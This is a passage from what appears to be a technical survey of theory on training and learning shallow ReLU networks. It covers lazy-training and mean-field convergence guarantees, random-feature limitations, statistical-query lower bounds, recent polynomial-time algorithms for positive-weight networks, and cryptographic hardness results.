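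3. While the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the error shrinks exponentially, so the total distance a neuron travels is finite. It is at most of order √n |y − u(0)| / (λ₀√m).
4. If m is large enough to make this distance smaller than R, the conditions in steps 2 and 3 keep each other true forever.

The squared initial error |y − u(0)|² is of order n/δ, so the required width is of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³). At this width, the training loss falls to zero exponentially with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start. For n = 1,000, λ₀ = 1/2 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²² neurons even if its constant is one. Du and colleagues expected better probability bounds to lower the required width.

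In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018), Allen-Zhu, Li and Song extended the result to ReLU networks of any depth whose width exceeds a polynomial in the number of examples, the number of layers and the inverse of the smallest distance between two inputs. They proved that in a small ball around the random start, the squared gradient is at least proportional to the loss. The ball therefore contains no saddle points or spurious minima, and gradient descent reaches nearly zero loss before it can leave. The probability that this guarantee fails shrinks faster than any power of the width. They concede that their polynomials are large and that practical training often leaves the ball.

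### Laziness comes from the scale

Training is lazy if the model behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model, wide or not, can be trained lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor α.

Changing the scaled output by 1 requires changing the unscaled output by only 1/α, so the weights move a distance of order 1/α. The curvature of the model then contributes about α · (1/α)² = 1/α, which is negligible for large α. The wide network fits this pattern with α = √m, because 1/√m times a sum of m terms equals √m times their average. In the same paper, a two-layer ReLU network became lazy when its initial weights had a large variance.

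### Why this is not weight recovery

For very wide networks, the loss is well behaved in a ball around the random start, whether or not a teacher exists, whereas the theorems about starting close to the true weights use a ball around the teacher. Du and colleagues assume nothing about the labels except that they are bounded, and they state that they do not try to recover an underlying network. Their experiments used 1,000 random inputs with random labels unrelated to the inputs, so there were no true weights to find.

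If a teacher does exist, extra width makes weight recovery less likely in this regime. In 100 dimensions, a random neuron typically starts about 84 to 96 degrees from any given teacher vector. In the example above, it turns by at most 8 degrees if m = 100 and by less than 1 degree if m = 10,000, so a neuron in the wider student typically ends training still nearly perpendicular to that vector.

Zero training loss doesn't guarantee function recovery either. On a new input, a lazily trained network's output depends on its initial random features, which are functions of the input chosen independently of the teacher. Training only changes how the network combines them. How well the student can match the teacher therefore depends on what fixed random features can represent.

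### One neuron that random features cannot represent

In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) first consider a linear teacher w*·x, where w* is a unit vector in d dimensions. If the student combines r linear features with random directions, its weight vector must lie in the r-dimensional space those directions span. When r = d/2, about half of the squared length of w* lies outside that space, and the error is at least 1/4 with a probability that tends to 1 exponentially fast in d.

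For a ReLU teacher the cost is exponential. The inputs are Gaussian, and the student is any combination u₁f₁(x) + … + uᵣfᵣ(x) of features drawn from a fixed distribution. Yehudai and Shamir proved that for some teacher ReLU(w*·x + b*), a mean squared error of at most 1/50 requires

r · max |uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd) / (200 d⁴)

for a constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest coefficient must therefore be exponential in the dimension. The features may be deep networks with random weights, kernel functions centred on training examples, or the on/off patterns of a lazy ReLU network.

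The proof uses a periodic zigzag function ψ, which is a sum of about 6d² ReLU pieces minus a constant. For a random vector w of length d, ψ(w·x) is almost uncorrelated with any function fixed in advance, so no combination of features with moderate coefficients can approximate it. If the features could approximate each ReLU piece well enough, adding up those approximations would approximate ψ(w·x), so there must be at least one piece they cannot approximate that well. The same lack of correlation explains why gradient descent fails to learn a single neuron with a fast-oscillating activation.

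The theorem requires high accuracy because the teacher's weight vector has length d³. If the teacher is rescaled so that this vector has length 1, the allowed squared error becomes 1/(50d⁶), or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ at d = 100. Rough approximation is much easier. The best quadratic approximation to a unit ReLU neuron without a bias has a mean squared error of 0.011, about 2% of the neuron's mean square, and a quadratic polynomial in 100 dimensions has only 5,151 coefficients. Yehudai and Shamir also proved that wide networks near their random start can learn polynomials of any fixed degree, though their bound on the width grows like d⁴⁸ for degree 2.

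Gradient descent on a single student neuron has no such limit on accuracy, so a theory that keeps the features fixed cannot explain why even one neuron can be learned.

### A network that beats every kernel

Li, Ma and Zhang (2020), in *Learning Over-Parametrized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks beyond NTK*, proved a gap between trained networks and kernels on a single task. The teacher is a₁|v₁·x| + … + a_d|v_d·x|, where the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors and the input x is Gaussian. The coefficients aᵢ are positive, of order 1/d, and add up to 1. Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), the teacher is a ReLU network with 2d neurons.

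The student is a ReLU network of polynomial width that starts at random and trains on polynomially many examples. It trains by gradient descent, except that the algorithm stops updating any neuron whose weight vector has grown too long. In the first stage, the student fits the constant and quadratic parts of the teacher. In the second, it fits the parts of degree 4 and higher, and after a long plateau, neurons start to line up with individual teacher vectors.

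The final population loss is at most of order 1/d^(1+Q), for a constant Q below 1/100, and this bound fails with probability at most one over a polynomial in d. Any kernel method with polynomially many examples has a loss of at least order 1/d on some teacher of this kind, with probability at least 0.999.

A loss of order 1/d is easy to reach here. If all output weights equal 1/d, always predicting the teacher's mean gives an error of 0.363/d, and the best quadratic polynomial gives 0.045/d. Kernels with polynomially many examples therefore improve on a constant prediction by at most a constant factor. The network does better than kernels by a factor of order d^Q, which grows without limit but very slowly. For Q = 0.01, it is 1.1 at d = 10,000. The proof shows that the network outperforms kernels, but it allows an error of up to order 1/d^(1+Q) and does not bound the distance between the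 student's neurons and the teacher's.

### The mean-field limit: neurons that do move

Li and colleagues use mean-field scaling, which multiplies the student's output by 1/m instead of 1/√m. In the one-example calculation, with positive output weights, each active neuron then has to move a distance of 2, whether m is 100 or 10,000. Under this scaling, features change during training however wide the network is.

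An infinitely wide network of this kind is a probability distribution ρ over weight vectors, and its output is the average of σ(w·x) over ρ. The output is linear in ρ, so the squared loss is convex in ρ. But convexity does not guarantee that gradient descent minimizes the loss, because it can only move existing neurons, not remove one and create another elsewhere.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, showed that gradient flow on an infinitely wide network cannot settle away from a global minimum if the initial neurons cover every direction. When a network is not at a global minimum, adding a tiny neuron in at least some positions would lower the loss. A finite network can still get stuck if it has no neurons in those positions. When the initial neurons cover every direction, gradient flow preserves that coverage for any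 finite time, so some neurons always remain where they can lower the loss. These neurons keep growing because the activation scales with its input.

The theorem needs infinite width because finitely many neurons can never cover every direction. The argument also applies to the planar teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues, for which spurious minima persist at every student width. A neuron in a suitable extra direction would let the student escape them.

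The theorem guarantees that if gradient flow converges, its limit is a global minimum, but it doesn't prove convergence or give a rate. For ReLU networks, Chizat and Bach had to write each weight as a signed square, because the gradient with respect to the usual weights is discontinuous. They illustrated the theory by training two-layer networks on two-dimensional inputs to match a teacher with four ReLU neurons. Training failed with five student neurons but succeeded with 10 and 100.

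*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the result to smooth relatives of the ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. It also covers Gaussian starting weights, while Chizat and Bach required the initial weights, or at least the output weights, to lie in a bounded region. The new guarantee still assumes that the flow converges.

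### From infinite to polynomial width

At the random start, a network with m neurons differs from its infinite-width limit by a squared error of order 1/m. The standard bound on this gap grows exponentially with training time. It remains useful for short training runs but becomes too weak for targets with a high information exponent, whose search phase takes time polynomial in d.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) showed in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* that the gap can grow much more slowly. A simplified version of the argument starts from the search equation for a single neuron, dq/ds = Cq^(k−1), where q is the overlap and k is the information exponent. A small error e in q grows at the relative rate (k − 1)Cq^(k−2), which is k − 1 times the relative growth rate of q, so e stays proportional to q^(k−1). As q rises from 1/√d to order 1, the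 error grows by a factor of d^((k−1)/2), which is 1,000 for k = 4 and d = 100. In the same example, the standard argument applies the fastest growth rate, about 3C, to the whole search time of 50/C, which gives a factor of exp(150), or about 10⁶⁵.

The full proof also has to control how errors in some neurons affect the others. It covers teachers σ(v·x) with an even polynomial σ whose Hermite coefficients are nonnegative and whose information exponent k is at least 4. The student's neurons have unit weight vectors and the same activation, and the inputs are Gaussian. With at least d^(13k) neurons (10¹⁰⁴ for k = 4 and d = 100) and d^(11k) examples, the network reaches any fixed small population loss with high probability. Because the weight vectors have length 1, a loss near zero forces almost all of them to line up with v or −v, so the theorem also gives approximate weight recovery. In lazy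 training, the number of examples must grow with the degree of σ, which can be far larger than k.

Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, bound the gap between finite- and infinite-width networks for all training time, rather than a limited period, when the infinite-width loss falls fast enough. Errors at late times matter less because the remaining gradient is small. The gap's total growth is at most an exponential of the integral of √L(s) over all time, where L(s) is the loss at time s. This integral is finite if L(s) falls like 1/s^c with c > 2.

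If the integral is also at most of order log d, the network can reach a loss of ε with a number of neurons, examples and steps that is polynomial in d/ε. For c = 3, the squared gap between the finite and infinite networks falls like 1/√m, so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times as many neurons. A loss that falls like 1/s², as in the experiments with spare student neurons and the error function, narrowly fails the condition. Glasgow and Bruna observed fast enough convergence in several synthetic examples with a smooth enough target, but in general one has to prove the rate separately.

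| | Lazy training (Du and colleagues) | Mean-field limit (Chizat and Bach) | Mean-field, finite width (Glasgow and colleagues, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output scaling | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/m |
| Width | Order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) | Infinite | At least d^(13k) |
| Data | n examples with any bounded labels | Any joint distribution of inputs and labels | At least d^(11k) examples from a teacher with one hidden direction |
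| Input assumption | Length 1, no two parallel | Finite moments and technical regularity | Gaussian |
| Movement of each neuron | Order 1/√m | Order 1 | Order 1 |
| Guarantee | Zero training loss, exponentially fast, with probability 1 − δ | Global minimum if training converges, no rate | Any fixed small population loss with high probability, and neurons near ±v |

### What practical training adds

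Neither kind of theorem covers networks of ordinary width in which several layers learn new features. The lazy theorems apply to networks with many layers, but only when the features stay close to their random starting values. In the mean-field theorems above, the features can change, but the network has only one hidden layer or one attention layer. Petit and colleagues say that there is still no general theory for finite networks that does not assume lazy scaling, a start near a good solution or special structure in the problem.

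The theorems also assume a different training procedure from the one used in experiments. The theorem of Du and colleagues allows a step size of order λ₀/n², which is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for 1,000 examples and λ₀ = 1/2, ignoring constants. Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained image classifiers with momentum and a learning rate that started at 0.1 and dropped twice, whereas their theorems assume plain gradient steps of a single, very small size. Still, much as the theory predicts, the gradient in these experiments stayed large enough to keep lowering the loss, even after the weights had left the ball in which the proof applies.

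## What no efficient algorithm can be expected to learn

Many of the failures described so far are specific to gradient descent. For example, when the teacher has 20 perpendicular ReLU neurons and the student has the same width, gradient descent fails from most random starts, but other methods recover the teacher in polynomial time. For some other networks, every efficient method seems to fail, including those not yet invented. Nobody can currently prove this outright, because a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. Theorists therefore either prove it for a restricted class of algorithms or assume that some problem from cryptography is hard.

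### Learning from averages

A statistical-query algorithm accesses the data only through queries. It submits a function q(x, y) of the input and the label, and receives the average of q over the data with an error of up to some tolerance τ. An average over n examples has an error of about 1/√n, so a tolerance of 0.001 corresponds to about a million examples. A query is correlational if it has the form y·g(x), so that the label enters only linearly.

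Gradient descent on the squared loss needs only correlational queries. If the student computes h(x), the gradient with respect to its weights is

2 E[h(x) ∇h(x)] − 2 E[y ∇h(x)]

The population gradient of the squared loss is the difference between two averages. One contains no labels, so anyone who knows the input distribution can compute it. The other averages the label times the gradient of the student's output, and estimating it takes one correlational query per weight. A lower bound for correlational queries therefore applies to gradient descent with slightly inaccurate population gradients, for a student of any architecture and width.

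The bound does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which processes examples one at a time. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof that stochastic gradient descent on a suitable network can imitate any polynomial-time learner. The networks in such proofs are artificial. According to *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025), one of them learns parities because its starting weights make it carry out Gaussian elimination. The same paper notes that standard training fails even on one fixed parity, the product of all the inputs. Statistical query bounds cannot explain this failure, because an algorithm for a single known target needs no queries.

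### Eight neurons that hide a plane

Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, construct teachers that correlational queries can hardly detect. They place 2k weight vectors at equal angles around a circle in a plane and give them output weights +1 and −1 in turn. With k = 4, the eight neurons compute

f = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2

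where x₁ and x₂ are coordinates in the plane. At (1, 0) the output is −0.414, and at the point 45 degrees further round the unit circle it is +0.414. In general, turning the plane by 180/k degrees swaps the positive and negative neurons, which reverses the sign of f.

Because of this symmetry, f has zero correlation with every polynomial of degree below k. Along a circle around the origin, f contains only waves that complete k, 3k, 5k, … cycles per turn, while the polynomial contains only waves with fewer than k cycles, so their product averages to zero. The function is still not negligible, since its mean square is 0.117 for k = 4, compared with 0.5 for a single neuron. For ReLU neurons k has to be even. For example, with k = 3 the six neurons are the 120-degree teacher minus its reversal, and this difference is zero everywhere.

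Now hide the plane at random in d dimensions. Two random planes overlap by about 1/√d, and since f has no part of degree below k, the functions on the two planes correlate by only about ρ = d^(−k/2), if each has mean square 1. Suppose a query g, also with mean square at most 1, has a correlation above τ with N of these functions. Adding the N functions with suitable signs and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives Nτ ≤ √(N + N²ρ), so

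N ≤ 1/(τ² − ρ)

For d = 10,000 and k = 4, ρ is about 10⁻⁸. At a tolerance of 0.001, a query can have a detectable answer for at most about a million planes, and zero is an acceptable answer for every other plane. The family contains exponentially many planes, so polynomially many queries can rule out only a tiny fraction of them.

The learner avoids this only if τ falls to about √ρ, which takes on the order of d^(k/2) examples. For 8, 16 and 32 neurons in 10,000 dimensions, that is about 10⁸, 10¹⁶ and 10³² examples, ignoring constants. The theorem itself proves only that the algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or a query with tolerance d^(−Ω(k)), where the size of the exponent is at least proportional to k. The degree k has the same role here as the information exponent has for a single direction.

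Goel and colleagues found a different family in the same year. Their networks use 2ᵏ neurons on k of the input coordinates, and reversing the sign of any one of these coordinates reverses the sign of the output, as in a parity. With k = 2, the network computes √2 · min(|x₁|, |x₂|), with the sign of x₁x₂. Networks on different sets of coordinates are exactly uncorrelated, so a query with tolerance τ rules out at most 1/τ² of them. With 1,000 inputs and k = 10, there are 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, and finding the right one at a tolerance of 0.001 takes at least 2.6 × 10¹⁷ queries. Training a student network with a million weights uses a million queries per step, so it would take about 260 billion steps. The number of queries grows like n^(log m) for n inputs and m neurons, more slowly than in the construction with a hidden plane.

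In their experiments, a student with 1,280 ReLU neurons trained on 6,000 examples from a 256-neuron teacher. Its training error fell almost to zero, but its test error stayed high. The teacher had only 14 inputs, which leaves 3,003 possible networks, too few for the lower bound to be large. The experiment shows that training fails on these teachers, but it is weak evidence about why.

### Why the hidden plane is still easy to find

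The learner can find the hidden plane by squaring the labels. Because f² is positive and grows with the distance from the origin, the average of y²(xxᵀ − I) equals the mean square of f times the projection onto that plane. A constant multiple of d examples is enough to estimate this matrix, whatever the value of k. The learner then only has to find the angle of the neurons within the plane. These teachers are therefore hard only for methods in which the label enters linearly. Training that reuses examples may also escape the bound, since it transforms the labels too.

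General statistical queries can also find the plane by repeated halving. Two planes that share only the origin give networks whose outputs agree with probability zero, so a query can test whether y equals f(x) for any plane in a chosen half of the family. The answer is 1 if the true plane is in that half and 0 otherwise. For N planes, this takes log₂ N queries. Computing these queries may take exponential time, but the model counts only the number of queries. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) traces this trick to Vempala and Wilmes. Because of it, the 2020 bounds for exact labels cover only correlational queries.

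Random labels block the trick. Goel and colleagues also consider labels of +1 or −1, where the network determines only the probability of each. Any query then splits into a part without y and a part that is linear in y:

q(x, y) = (q(x, 1) + q(x, −1))/2 + y · (q(x, 1) − q(x, −1))/2

Every query is thus as weak as a correlational one, and the lower bound holds for all statistical-query algorithms.

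### Positive output weights

If every output weight is positive, the neurons cannot cancel each other, so the second moment always determines the whole subspace that the teacher's vectors span. In 2020, Diakonikolas and colleagues combined this fact with an exhaustive search inside the subspace. For k neurons and relative error ε, their algorithm runs in time poly(d/ε) + (k/ε)^O(k²), which is practical only for very few neurons.

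The first algorithms with time and sample size polynomial in d, k and 1/ε together came in October 2026, in two separate papers. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*, describe one of them. The teacher's vectors may be linearly dependent or arbitrarily close together. The algorithm has five steps:

1. It estimates the average of y·x and uses it to subtract the teacher's linear part from the labels, which leaves a weighted sum of the terms |wᵢ·x|/2.
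2. It draws random probe vectors u and estimates the matrix Σ βᵢ |wᵢ·u|²ᵖ wᵢwᵢᵀ for each, where βᵢ is the i-th output weight. The high power exaggerates small differences. Suppose the teacher has 20 neurons of equal weight, and u overlaps with w₁ twice as much as with any other vector. At p = 5, the other 19 neurons together count for less than 2% of what w₁ does, so the top eigenvector lies almost along w₁. The probes have complex entries, which keeps the sampling error from growing too fast with p.
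3. To improve a candidate v, it keeps mostly examples with v·x near zero and rescales them. On these examples, the labels match a new network whose vectors point almost along the parts of the wᵢ perpendicular to v. Applying step 2 to this network shows which way to turn v, and each round reduces the angles by a constant factor.
4. It discards candidates that are far from every teacher vector, and keeps only one from each group of near-duplicates. At most k remain.
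5. It fits the output weights by constrained least squares.

With probability at least 2/3, the algorithm's output has a relative error of at most ε. The output is a linear function plus at most k absolute values, so it need not match the teacher neuron by neuron. The algorithm never determines which way a vector points, may use one candidate for several nearby neurons, and can ignore neurons with an output weight below about √ε/k. It therefore needs no assumption about the vectors. It learns the function of the 120-degree teacher as easily as any other, even though that teacher's weights are not unique.

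Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, proves the other result, which appeared slightly earlier. Here the output is itself a ReLU network with positive weights and at most k + min(k, d) neurons. One theorem also covers arbitrary labels, for which the excess error is at most ε plus a constant times k³ log^4.5(2k/ε) times the squared distance from the labels' conditional mean to the best network with k neurons. For k = 20 and ε = 0.01, the squared distance is multiplied by about 100 million even if the constant is 1, so the bound is useful only when the conditional mean is almost exactly such a network.

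### Output weights of both signs

With mixed signs, the known algorithms are much slower. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gave the first algorithm that runs in polynomial time for every fixed number of neurons k. Chen and Narayanan's *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (2023) reduced the running time to (dk/ε)^O(k²), and Diakonikolas and Kane's *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2023) reduced it to (dk/ε)^O(k). For d = 100, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10⁴⁰⁰ and 10⁴⁰ steps if the hidden constants are 1.

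The correlational lower bound also requires an exponent proportional to k, but that bound does not apply to all algorithms. Diakonikolas and colleagues state in the 2026 paper that nobody knows whether mixed-sign networks without biases can be learned in fully polynomial time. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and Kane returns a function that is not a one-hidden-layer ReLU network, so it has no weights to compare with the teacher's.

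A learner that can choose its own inputs does better. By querying the network this way, a 2021 algorithm learns any one-hidden-layer ReLU network in polynomial time, including networks with mixed signs and biases.

### One hidden layer with biases and a little noise

*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Li, Zadik and Zampetakis, 2024) gives evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn such networks in general from random examples with slightly noisy labels. The argument starts from a cryptographic problem called continuous learning with errors. The input x is Gaussian, w is a hidden unit vector, and the label is the fractional part of γ w·x plus a little noise, with γ at least 2√d. The task is to distinguish such labels from uniformly random ones.

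In 10,000 dimensions γ is at least 200, so the label goes through at least 200 cycles when w·x changes by 1. A guess for w that is half a degree off is typically wrong by more than a cycle, so it is no better than a random guess.

A ReLU network can compute a zigzag version of this label. Between w·x = −5 and 5, a zigzag with γ = 200 has 2,000 periods with two corners each, so about 4,000 neurons with different biases are enough. The theorem covers networks with more than order √(d log d) neurons and Gaussian noise whose size is one over any polynomial in d. A polynomial-time learner that predicts even slightly better than the mean label would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for GapSVP, a lattice problem. A lattice consists of all whole-number combinations of d independent vectors. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether the lattice's shortest nonzero vector is shorter than a given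 length or longer than that length by a polynomial factor.

If the noise is absent or exponentially small, LLL, a lattice algorithm from 1982, can learn a single cosine neuron that oscillates just as fast, even though gradient descent cannot. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis leave open whether a similar method could learn all one-hidden-layer networks from noise-free labels.

### Two hidden layers, even without noise

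Chen and colleagues closed this escape route for networks with one more layer. They build on a method by Daniely and Vardi that turns a hard problem on bits into one with Gaussian inputs. The signs of a Gaussian input z are random bits, and a steep ReLU ramp can read them off, except when a coordinate is very close to zero. The network is

ReLU( b(ramp(z)) − N(z₁) − … − N(z_d) )

where b is the hard function on bits, with values between 0 and 1, and N is at least 1 wherever the ramp is unreliable. A single unreliable coordinate therefore makes the output zero. Anyone with examples of b can attach random magnitudes to the bits, work out the new labels and pass the result to a learner for Gaussian inputs. If that learner succeeds, it has learned b. The original method takes three hidden layers, and Chen and colleagues reduce this to two.

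If b is a parity, no statistical-query algorithm learns these networks to small error in polynomial time, and the proof uses no unproved assumptions. The halving trick fails here because any two of the networks have equal outputs on a constant fraction of inputs.

To cover all algorithms, the proof takes b from a problem called Learning with Rounding. Its label is w·x modulo a whole number q, rounded to one of a few values. The rounding acts as noise, although the label is an exact function of the input. Chen and colleagues also prove that some networks of constant depth stay hard to learn even when the algorithm can query the network on inputs of its choice, if either the Diffie-Hellman assumption or the Learning with Errors assumption holds.

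### Other inputs and ordinary-looking weights

Before 2020, hardness proofs usually needed either unnatural inputs or unnatural target functions. Shamir's *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) proves one result of each kind. Simple ReLU networks are hard to learn for some input distribution, because they can encode the intersections of halfspaces in Klivans and Sherstov's hardness theorem. Under Gaussian inputs, gradient methods fail on periodic targets.

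Networks with random weights can still be hard to learn if the input distribution is arbitrary. In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020), Daniely and Vardi prove that most networks with weights drawn from several natural distributions are hard for any algorithm to learn. Goel and colleagues note that this proof uses non-Gaussian inputs and clips the network's output. When the inputs are Gaussian, the networks proved hard to learn have carefully arranged weights. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) emphasises that the earlier proofs for specific input distributions do not apply to non-degenerate weights or to weights with a little random noise added.

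| Result | Teacher | Inputs | What fails | Assumption | Do noise-free labels escape? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues; Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) | One hidden layer, mixed signs | Gaussian | Correlational queries | None | No |
| Li, Zadik and Zampetakis | One hidden layer, with biases | Gaussian | Every efficient algorithm | GapSVP is hard for quantum computers | Open |
| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Gaussian | All statistical queries | None | No |
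| Chen and colleagues | Two hidden layers | Gaussian | Every efficient algorithm | Learning with Rounding is hard | No |
| Shamir | One hidden layer | Some distribution | Every efficient algorithm | A lattice problem is hard | No |
| Daniely and Vardi | One hidden layer, random weights, clipped output | Some distribution | Every efficient algorithm | Random instances of a problem are hard | No |

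### How firm the assumptions are

The lattice assumptions appear to stand as of December 2026, with no efficient attack publicly known. GapSVP is the best supported of them. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis add that even a learner that tolerates only noise far below any polynomial level would be a breakthrough, because it would beat the accuracy that LLL has guaranteed since 1982.

Learning with Rounding has somewhat weaker support. The proofs that it is as hard as standard lattice problems apply only if the number of examples is limited relative to q, whereas a learner in Chen and colleagues' theorem may draw any polynomial number. Its hardness with that many examples is a separate conjecture, though several proposed post-quantum encryption schemes rely on it. The Diffie-Hellman assumption would fail against a large quantum computer, but the theorem on queries also holds under Learning with Errors,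 which is a lattice assumption.

*From Approximation to Emergence* adds that such a hardness bound is only as strong as its assumption and the input distribution it uses. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) proves that, with noisy labels, learning even a single halfspace through the origin is cryptographically hard when the inputs are Gaussian.
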